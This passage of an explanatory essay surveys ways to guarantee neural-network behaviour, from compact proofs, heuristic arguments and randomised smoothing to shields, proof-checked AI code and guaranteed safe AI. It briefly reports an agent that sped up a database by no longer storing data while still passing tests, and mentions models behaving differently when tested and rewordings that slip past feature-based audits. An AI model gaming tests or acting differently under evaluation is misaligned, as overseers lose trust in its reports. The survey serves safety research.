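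2. Check that attending fully to a number gives that number an output score of 1 and every other number a score of 0, with an error of at most 0.2.
3. The right answer then scores at least 0.71−0.2=0.51, and any other answer at most 0.29+0.2=0.49. So the network is always right.

Step 1 takes 63 comparisons and step 2 takes 64×64 = 4,096. If a check fails, the proof can still give a weaker bound. For instance, if the score for 11 is only 1 higher than the score for 10, we can count every input whose largest number is 11 as wrong. There are 6,095 of these, so the network is right on at least 99.96% of inputs.

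The proof uses the explanation of the network only to choose what to check, and never assumes that it is correct. If the explanation is wrong, the checks fail and the bound gets weaker. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The explanation can come from anywhere, just as an untrusted search can supply the multipliers for a Farkas certificate.

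Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs and that more accurate accounts lead to tighter bounds, so one could use the bound to grade an explanation. However, they couldn't do much to shorten the part about copying, which corresponds to the 4,096 checks in step 2. The proofs also gave them no new kind of insight into the networks.

The main obstacle is unexplained error, which many parts of a deep network add. In the example, the proof still works with a copying error of 0.2, but only just. If a second part of the network added another unexplained error of up to 0.2, the right answer could score as little as 0.31 and a wrong one as much as 0.69, so the proof would fail. The two errors may nearly always cancel in practice, but unless we know why, we could prove that they cancel only by checking a great many combinations, which is the work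 the account was supposed to save us.

Applying compact proofs to a large language model would require an account of how the model works, or at least of how it produces the behaviour being proved. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand fully how networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now gives more of its effort to work likely to help AI safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

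A compact proof can work from an incomplete account of the network, so these decisions don't rule one out. But the proof has to bound the effect of everything the account leaves out, which in a large model is most of the network.

Many interpretations of language models rely on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the values in one layer from a small number of active features, each with a readable label. The labels are informative about the model only if the rebuilt values are close to the real ones. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, a request about growing a pathogen activated features for the biological sense of "culture". After a slight rewording, the strongest features were about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

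Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to prove limits on how far the values rebuilt by autoencoders can be from GPT-2's real ones. In layer 1 the typical bound is below 1 for each coordinate, which is about as much as the real values themselves move when the text changes. The bounds get worse in later layers, partly because the errors themselves are larger there, as direct searches found. Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 reduced the bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features can be proved to stay among the strongest when the text changes.

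These proofs each cover a single layer. Ladner and Althoff obtained similar ones for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The input region for each layer comes from sampled texts, so it may not contain every value that a permitted rewording produces. Connecting the layers would require showing that each layer's output region fits inside the next layer's input region, much as Hoare's rule for sequences requires the first command's postcondition to match the second's precondition. For layer 6, the regions are still about five times too small for this.

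Zhang and colleagues' first-layer bounds can also test a published account without using an autoencoder. Other researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2 that attend from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues proved for all 60 test sentences that the first head keeps its top token when the vectors can move by 0.0005. They could prove the same of the second head for only one sentence.

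### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest that, for errors no account explains, researchers use heuristic estimates of the typical case instead of worst-case bounds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, works mainly on such estimates. A heuristic argument starts from some known facts and treats quantities as independent unless those facts connect them. New facts can raise or lower its estimate, whereas a proof stays valid whatever else we learn.

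The small network from the section on verifiers gives an example. It computes a=x₁+x₂ and b=x₁−x₂. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. How often are a and b both above 1? Each is above 1 with probability 1/8, so if we treat them as independent, the estimate is 1/8×1/8=1/64. Then somebody notices that a+b=2x₁, which is never more than 2. So a and b can't both be above 1, and the estimate drops to 0. (Measuring the correlation between a and b wouldn't have helped, because it is zero.)

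According to 4o4-ai's *Competing with sampling*, a summary of ARC's agenda, ARC has aimed since 2025 to estimate properties of a network's outputs more efficiently than random sampling can. Sampling is poor at finding rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests will probably miss it. ARC wants to combine a detector for catastrophic outputs with a description of the network's structure to estimate how often the detector would go off. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate, even if they had never seen a catastrophic output.

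ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that the organisation plans to find mechanistic explanations of network behaviour and use them to detect and address misalignment, and calls this plan "an ambitious bet".

Somebody or something has to find the relevant facts, and for a language model there are enormously many. One is that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which no deeper principle predicts. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* describes the hope that optimisation can find good heuristic arguments the way training finds good weights. The argument would then include "Obama follows Barack" as an assumption to the extent that the model had learned it in training.

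An estimate that leaves out a fact can be too low as well as too high. If the second unit in our network had the same weights as the first, the estimate would still start at 1/64, but the true value would be 1/8. The argument would contain no false claims, but it would leave out the fact that the two units are the same. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for safety, so I wouldn't treat a low heuristic estimate as a guarantee, though it could be much better evidence than a sample that happened to contain no failures.

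### Testing without a failure

Statistical guarantees need no account of the network. They replace it with assumptions about where the inputs come from.

The simplest guarantee comes from ordinary testing. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that it passes n independent random tests is (1−p)^n. For p=0.1% and n=3,000, this is 0.999^3000, or just under 5%. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. The 95% describes the reliability of the method: if the true rate were above 0.1%, 3,000 tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

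In general the bound is about 3/n, so a claim of one failure in a million takes about three million tests. Several ordinary mistakes make it void:

- The tests come from a different distribution than real use. A model that could tell tests from real use, and behaved differently, would cause the same problem.
- The tests aren't independent. A hundred rewordings each of 30 questions can be worth little more than 30 tests.
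- The developers fix the failures they find and then run the same tests again.
- The grader misses failures. If it misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

Even when the bound is valid, a model that fails on 0.1% of a million daily requests fails 1,000 times a day. The bound doesn't protect against someone looking for a failure, because they don't pick inputs at random.

### Generalisation bounds

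Passing 3,000 fresh tests is evidence about one finished network. A generalisation bound instead uses the training examples, which are biased evidence because training selected the network for doing well on them. The bound therefore has to cover every network that training could have selected.

Take a network that somebody fixed before seeing the data. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error rate on n independent examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). If every possible network has a description b bits long, there are at most 2^b of them, and adding up the chances for all of them gives the following. With probability at least 1−δ, whichever network training selects,

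true error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Storing GPT-2's 124 million weights at 16 bits each takes about 2 billion bits. With ten million training documents and one yes-or-no prediction scored in each, the bound limits the true error rate to the training error plus about 8.3. An error rate can't be above 1, so this bound gives no information. If the network could be described in one million bits, the true error rate would be at most about 19 percentage points above the training error.

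Making the network compressible can give a useful bound, for example by fixing random starting weights in advance and training only a small number of adjustments stored at low precision. The bound then applies only to the compressed network, which may be less accurate than the original.

The formula assumes that the examples are independent, but web pages copy from one another and neighbouring tokens in a document depend on each other, so one can't count every token as an example. The way of describing networks must also be chosen before anyone looks at the data. The error in the formula is whatever the developers scored in training. For a language model, this is usually the error in predicting the next token, so even a tight bound doesn't show whether the model's answers are true.

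### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a more robust classifier from an existing one by taking a vote over randomly altered inputs. For example, a filter for harmful requests can hide each word with probability 0.9, classify what is left, repeat this many times and report the majority answer.

If an attacker replaces three words of the request, all three are hidden with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, and the classifier then receives exactly what it would have received from the original. The attack can therefore move the vote by at most about 27 percentage points. If 80% of the votes for the original request were "harmful", at least about 53% still are, whatever the new words are. In general, if we hide each word with probability h, replacing k words moves the vote by at most 1−h^k.

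The standard version for images and other vectors adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. If one label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, it keeps its majority for every input within straight-line distance

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ=0.25 and p=0.99, the distance is 0.25×2.33, or about 0.58.

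Neither proof depends on the network's internals, so the network's size matters only because every answer takes many runs. That is a great advantage over bound propagation, but the network has to work on damaged inputs, and few tasks can be done with nine words in ten missing. We also have to estimate the vote from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level, as in ordinary testing. The guarantee covers the vote, not the original classifier. The word-hiding proof doesn't cover attackers who insert words instead of replacing them.

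### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction accepts that the model makes mistakes and lets it give several answers. To include the right answer 90% of the time:

1. Collect 999 questions with known answers that played no part in training.
2. For each, compute a score that is high when the model finds the right answer unlikely, such as 1 minus the probability it gave that answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
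4. For a new question, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 999, its right answer's score is equally likely to take any position when we sort all 1,000 scores. So with probability at least 900/1,000 that score is at or below the threshold, which puts the right answer in the set. With n other questions and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, among those n questions' sorted scores.

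The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every order of the 1,000 questions was equally likely. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model reaches the same 90% by producing larger sets, which may even contain every possible answer. A user therefore also needs to know how large the sets are.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over questions. If a tenth of the questions are about medicine, the sets could miss the right answer to all of them and still reach 90% overall. A developer who needs the guarantee for medical questions has to calibrate on those separately. The method works well for multiple-choice tests, but in free text nobody can list all the possible answers, and a sample of candidates from the model may not include the right one.

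### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What it covers | What makes it void |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | every input in a region around a given one | a bug in the verifier; rounding or a different order of operations in deployment |
| Compact proof | a share of all inputs to a task | the same |
| Heuristic argument | the average over a distribution | it gives no certainty to begin with, and a missing fact can make it badly wrong |
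| Tests without a failure | random inputs, for one network | real use that differs from the tests |
| Generalisation bound | random inputs, for every network that training could select | dependent examples; a description scheme chosen after seeing the data |
| Randomised smoothing | every input within a distance of a given one, for the vote | a kind of change that the proof didn't allow for |
| Conformal prediction | random new questions, on average | questions from a new source |

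A user of a large language model can't rely on methods that average over random inputs when an attacker chooses the inputs. Bound propagation and smoothing do allow for an attacker, but only one who makes limited changes to a given text, not one who writes a completely new request. Compact proofs can cover every input, but so far only for small networks with simple tasks.

All of these methods also assume that the network answering the user is the one that was analysed. A user who reaches a model over the internet can't normally check this, and the provider or a middleman might have substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that addresses this with cryptographic proofs. The provider first commits to a particular model, then proves for each response that this model produced it. Such a proof is a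 certificate in the same sense as Marabou's, but it covers a single computation and is just as valid when the response is wrong or harmful.

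## How to build a proved system around a learned component

FlashProve can show which model produced a response, but the response may still be wrong. For some tasks, another program can check whether the response is correct, so it doesn't matter which model produced it. Engineers can prove a system with such a checker correct even if they can prove nothing useful about its model.

### Checking each output

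Suppose we have a fast sorting program that nobody trusts, perhaps a neural network. We ask it for the sorted list and for the position that each item had in the original. For the input 7, 3, 7, 1, a correct response is:

| Sorted item | 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the input | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A checker then tests that

- no item is smaller than the one before it
- every position from 1 to 4 occurs exactly once
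- each item equals the input's item at the stated position.

The first test guarantees that the output is in order, and the other two guarantee that it has the same items as the input, including both 7s. This argument is a soundness proof for the checker, and it holds for any sorter, even a badly trained or malicious one.

The proof doesn't guarantee that any output will pass, because the sorter might always return nonsense, which the checker would reject. We can fix this by adding a slow sorting program with a correctness proof, which takes over whenever the checker rejects an output or the sorter takes too long. The system then always sorts correctly, and the untrusted sorter affects only its speed.

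A proof assistant's kernel checks mathematical proofs, so an AI can search for them by any method. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which runs Anthropic's model Fable 5 without extra training. An agent gives parts of a problem to other agents, sometimes more than 300, and each reports back only what it found, such as a finished lemma.

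EasyProver does not rely on an agent's claim of success. The finished proof must also pass comparator, a tool that checks untrusted Lean proofs. EasyProver solved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an American university competition, and all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### AI-written code that comes with a proof

An AI can also deliver a program together with a proof that it meets a specification, and the user can check the proof before running the program. George Necula proposed pairing programs with proofs in the 1990s, long before AI could write the proofs, and called the method proof-carrying code.

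AI has become good at this very quickly. *VERINA* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 189 programs in Lean, none longer than 38 lines, each with a description in English, a specification and tests. The best model at the time proved 4.9% of them correct in one attempt. Ganguly and colleagues compare EasyProver with earlier systems on this and other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | An earlier result | EasyProver, October 2026 |
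|---|---|---|
| VERINA: short programs | 4.9% proved | 100% proved or refuted |
| CLEVER: short programs | 54.0% proved | 79.0% of the 143 tasks that work in a recent Lean version |
| NTP4VC: statements from real verification projects | 3.0% proved | 99.5% proved or refuted |
| AEGIS: code translated from Rust | – | 52.7% proved |

In 2025 a system from the company Harmonic proved 160 of the statements in the VERINA benchmark and refuted 23. The refutations show mistakes in the benchmark, since at least 23 of its programs don't meet their own specifications.

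AEGIS is harder because proofs about its programs have to account for the limits of real machines, such as overflow. For example, (a+b)/2 is the average of two numbers in ordinary arithmetic, but on a machine a+b may overflow even when the average would fit. Ganguly and colleagues had an AI solve programming puzzles in Rust, then used Aeneas to translate the solutions into Lean. With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts. An AI wrote the statements, so some of the unproved ones may be false.

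A low success rate means that users more often have to do without a proof, but the accepted proofs are no less reliable. A bad specification is worse, because the user gets a valid proof of the wrong thing.

CLEVER shows how common bad specifications are. For each of its 161 problems, an AI gets an English description and has to write a formal specification, prove it equivalent to a human-written one, write the program, and prove the program correct. In the original tests, no system completed more than one problem. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer agents on CLEVER and found that the human-written specifications for 80 of the 161 problems were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

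One common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Suppose a function should return the largest item of a list. A sensible specification is "if the list isn't empty, the output is its largest item". No program can meet the specification "the list isn't empty, and the output is its largest item", because the input may be an empty list.

Other mistakes make a specification too weak, so that a wrong program can meet it. Lean correctly accepted Claude Opus 4.6's proofs that 104 programs met their human-written specifications, but the audit had found flaws in the specifications for 34 of them. Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. Comparing the human-written specifications with ones an AI had written separately exposed most of the rest, which supports the earlier advice to have two people formalise the same idea.

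When Claude could write its own specification, it completed 151 of the 157 feasible problems. Lean checked that each program meets Claude's specification, but not that the specification fits the English description. The agents judged that themselves, and the researchers then inspected their judgements.

A fixed specification is most useful when the code keeps changing. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a data compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the code to make it faster, and a change could stay only if the proof still worked. In one test, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust program, though other libraries were faster than both.

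This specification is a good one to optimise against, but it isn't enough alone. A program that returns every file unchanged would meet it, so the developers also have to measure how small the files get. Lorica wrote about an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result still passed all the tests.

### Overriding unsafe actions

A car's controller acts many times a second and its actions can't be undone, so a check on them has to look ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a component called a shield, which either gives a learned controller a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action it chooses. In one of the paper's examples, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

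With some simple numbers, we can compute the shield by hand. Suppose the car is d metres from the edge. Every second the controller raises the speed by 1 metre per second, lowers it by 1 or leaves it alone, and the car then moves for a second at the new speed. If the new speed is w, the car moves w metres at once and at least (w−1)+(w−2)+…+1 metres more before it can stop. So the shield allows speed w only if d is at least w(w+1)/2. Here is what happens to a controller that always picks the highest speed allowed:

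| Distance to the edge | Current speed | Highest speed allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The car stops exactly at the edge.

For more complicated systems, a program can compute the shield by working backwards. It marks every state in which the disaster has happened, then every state in which every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until there are no new states to mark. In each unmarked state, at least one action is certain to lead to an unmarked state. The shield allows only such actions, so by induction over time, a system that starts in an unmarked state never reaches a marked one. This holds for any controller, including one that acts almost at random at the start of training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that does this for small games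 on a grid without requiring users to write the model.

The proof depends on the model of the environment, which can be crude but has to allow for everything that can really happen. Suppose ice makes the brakes fail once, when the car is 2 metres from the edge at speed 2. The car reaches the edge still at speed 2 and goes over a second later. Adding such failures to the model makes the shield stricter. But if the model allows the brakes to fail forever, the only safe speed is 0, and the shield never lets the car start.

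An obvious remedy is to accept a small probability of disaster, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this has a drawback. Suppose the accepted probability is one half, and a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each offering a harmless action and a fatal one. The agent meets the specification if it takes the fatal action only in the first room, or only in the second.

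A shield that never interferes with acceptable agents would have to allow the fatal action in both rooms. But then it would also allow an agent that takes the fatal action in both and always dies. The shield can't distinguish this agent from the acceptable ones, because it observes only the room that the agent reaches. So a safe shield has to block some acceptable agents.

Many practical shields assess each action separately by the risk it adds, so they don't guarantee safety over a whole sequence of actions. If each of a hundred actions has an independent 1% risk of causing disaster, the probability of disaster is about 63%.

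### Using a proved property as a premise

If a verifier can prove that the network never chooses an unsafe action, the system doesn't need a shield. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, proposes languages in which engineers can write a program that contains a network, together with all the proofs needed to cross the embedding gap between a property of the network and the safety of the whole program.

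*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much vancomycin damages the kidneys, and too little may fail to cure the infection. Every 12 hours the network receives the drug's concentration in the patient's blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose.

The model of the body is a single equation. A dose D raises the concentration after a time t by

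D × kₐ/(V(kₐ−kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and V is a volume. The rise reaches a peak and then falls. The peak is proportional to the dose, so we can write it as rD, where r depends only on the patient.

The network property is that if the current concentration c is between 0 and the safe limit, then c + r × (the network's dose) is at most the limit. A network verifier can check this because r is a fixed number for each patient.

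The system theorem is that the concentration never exceeds the limit, however many doses the system gives, as long as the time between doses is at least the time a dose takes to reach its peak.

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. When the system gives a new dose, the earlier ones have passed their peaks, so the drug level from them can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak. The network property guarantees that the total stays within the limit, so the same argument works for the next dose.

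Suppose the concentration limit is 20 and each 100 mg adds at most 1.5 to the concentration. At a concentration of 14, the network may give up to 400 mg. If the concentration has fallen to 11 by the next dose, the network may give up to 600 mg.

As in the road example for Vehicle, the induction runs over time and not over the network's layers. Vehicle translates the property for the two tools that do the proving, Marabou for the network and Rocq for the theorem. Sirman and colleagues list several links that remain unproved:

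- Marabou's result enters Rocq as an axiom, without a certificate, so a mistake in the translation could invalidate the theorem.
- Nobody has proved Marabou sound.
- The equation treats the body as a single volume, and more accurate models exist.
- Nobody has evaluated how well the network treats patients. Its training data were synthetic.

Marabou can already produce certificates, so somebody could close much of the first two gaps by connecting existing tools. Proving the theorem would not close the last gap, because a network that always gives a tiny dose would satisfy the theorem and leave the infection untreated.

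The theorem has a gap for patients who start with the drug in their blood. The first dose depends on this initial amount, but the total in the theorem includes only the doses that the system gives. The gap seems easy to repair if the initial amount is only declining, because the induction still works with a declining term added. A patient who swallowed a dose just before the system took over is a harder case, because the amount in the blood from that dose may still be rising.

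A doctor would probably notice first that the equation describes the wrong way of giving the drug. It models a dose by mouth, but the gut absorbs very little vancomycin, so hospitals give it through a drip for severe infections. The method could work with a different equation, but checking in Rocq would not have revealed this mistake.

Engineers often have no equation at all. Elbit Systems, a defence company, is working with the Hebrew University to verify a network that looks for wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, planted artificial fire signals in real background images and tested two properties of the network's score:

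| Property | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the signal up to twice as strong never takes the score below its original value | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| The score stays above the alarm threshold for every permitted position, blur and strength of the signal | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

(The setup gives the number of blur tests as 1,698, but the reported outcomes add up to 2,011.)

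Refaeli and colleagues made the first property manageable by adding a layer in front of the network that computes the image from the signal's strength. If b is the background, t the signal and s its strength, the image is b+st. The verifier then has to search a range for one number instead of 1,250 pixel values, and every test finished within five minutes. The blur property requires a search over four numbers, and most of its tests timed out after four hours.

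Many of the 877 failures could be harmless. For example, if the alarm threshold is 0.9, a score that falls from 0.98 to 0.97 violates the first property but still raises the alarm. The 212 blur failures are more worrying, because in each one some fire signal in the permitted range raises no alarm. The team analyses such cases to decide how to retrain the network.

Komendantskaya describes how to build a property into training by turning it into a penalty. If f(s) is the score at strength s, and the original signal has s = 1, the penalty max(0, f(1)−f(s)) is positive whenever a stronger signal gets a lower score than the original. Training reduces the penalty only on the examples used, so engineers still need a verifier afterwards.

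VeriFIRE has no theorem about the whole system. The manufacturer's formula for blur was too complicated for the verifier, so the team trained a second network to approximate it. The second network's errors in tests were smaller than the sensor's noise, but nobody has verified that network. A third network picks out the suspicious parts of each image, and if it misses a fire, the verified network never receives the image.

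### Extending the idea to advanced AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using output checking to control AI systems far more capable than people. Such a system would have to supply a proof of safety with its programs and actions, and secure hardware would carry out nothing without one, so nobody would need to establish whether its goals are good. In the paper's example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, but DNA synthesisers, drones and the chips that run the AI all work only with a proof of safety, so these checks could block the plan at every stage.

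Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people rely on will generally not be neural networks. AI would discover an algorithm, and people with AI assistance would specify what the code must do. AI would then write ordinary code and prove that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered writing the code and proving it the two hard steps. AI can now often do both for short programs, and CLEVER suggests that the specifications are the bigger problem. The discovery step also remains hard for tasks like recognising pedestrians, because nobody has turned what a neural network learns for such tasks into ordinary code.

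In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader approach called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world
- a **safety specification**, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

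Vancomycert has all three on a small scale: the equation for the drug, the limit on its concentration, and Marabou together with Rocq.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has taken up the approach in its Safeguarded AI programme and partly funded Komendantskaya's paper through a grant. Komendantskaya also co-authored Vancomycert, whose network has only about 9,000 parameters.

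Critics' first objection is that nobody knows how to specify harm. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is complex, and suggest starting with requirements that are easier to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. That would be well worth proving, but an intruder with a stolen password has valid credentials, so even this specification leaves out something the computer's users care about.

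The world model is a bigger problem. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, we would need a model of what it does in the human body and how it might spread. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that no adequate models of such things exist. One reply is that a world model only has to be cautious, not exact, and that the guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm.

This reply works for a car approaching a cliff, but not for an unfamiliar virus. A model that allowed for everything we don't know about immune systems would include a possible disaster for almost any sequence, so the synthesiser would never run, just as the car whose brakes might fail forever would never drive. A synthesiser could instead check that a sequence shares no long stretch with a known pathogen. We could prove that such a checker works, and it would stop some attacks, but it would let a new kind of pathogen through.

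Dickson also objects that even a perfect model needs initial data that nobody can measure. Vancomycert needs accurate values for the patient's kₐ, kₑ and V as well as the current concentration. In the earlier example, suppose a sensor reads 14 when the true concentration is 16. The permitted 400 mg could then raise the concentration to 22, above the limit of 20. If we know the sensor is never off by more than 2, we can add 2 to each reading, which reduces the largest permitted dose to about 267 mg. This works only if somebody can bound the error, which is realistic for a concentration in the blood but not for the state of a whole society.

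The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raised two doubts before these proposals appeared. He thought that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. That risk seems minor compared with ordinary modelling mistakes, such as leaving out the moon or the ice. He also doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a realistic AI system would never drift far from its original goal. Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme largely avoids this problem because it requires proofs about particular programs and actions, not about every goal the AI might come to have.

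Their scheme needs every manufacturer of powerful hardware to take part. They call for global standards, because a single factory selling unrestricted chips would let people bypass all the proofs.

### Which tasks have a checker?

| Task | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Find the factors of a large number | their product | – |
| Prove a theorem | every step | whether the formal statement is the intended one |
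| Write a program | a proof that it meets its specification | whether the specification is what users need |
| Plan a route | whether the roads connect, and how long they are | whether a road is flooded today |
| Choose a drug dose | the concentration that the model predicts | whether the model fits the patient |
| Summarise a report | whether the quotations occur in it | whether the summary is fair |
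| Label a photograph | whether the label is on the permitted list | whether it is the right label |

A complete checker is possible when we can define a correct answer using only data the computer already has, as we can for factoring and sorting. With photographs, the computer has all the pixels, but nobody can define a correct answer in terms of them. With a route, a correct answer is easy to define, but the computer may not know that a road is flooded.

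Engineers can sometimes divide a task to shrink the part that cannot be proved correct. If a model reads letters and computes somebody's tax, for example, any part of the answer may be wrong. If the model only copies the amounts from the letters into a form, a program with a correctness proof can compute the tax. Somebody still has to compare the form with the letters, but that is much easier than checking the whole calculation.
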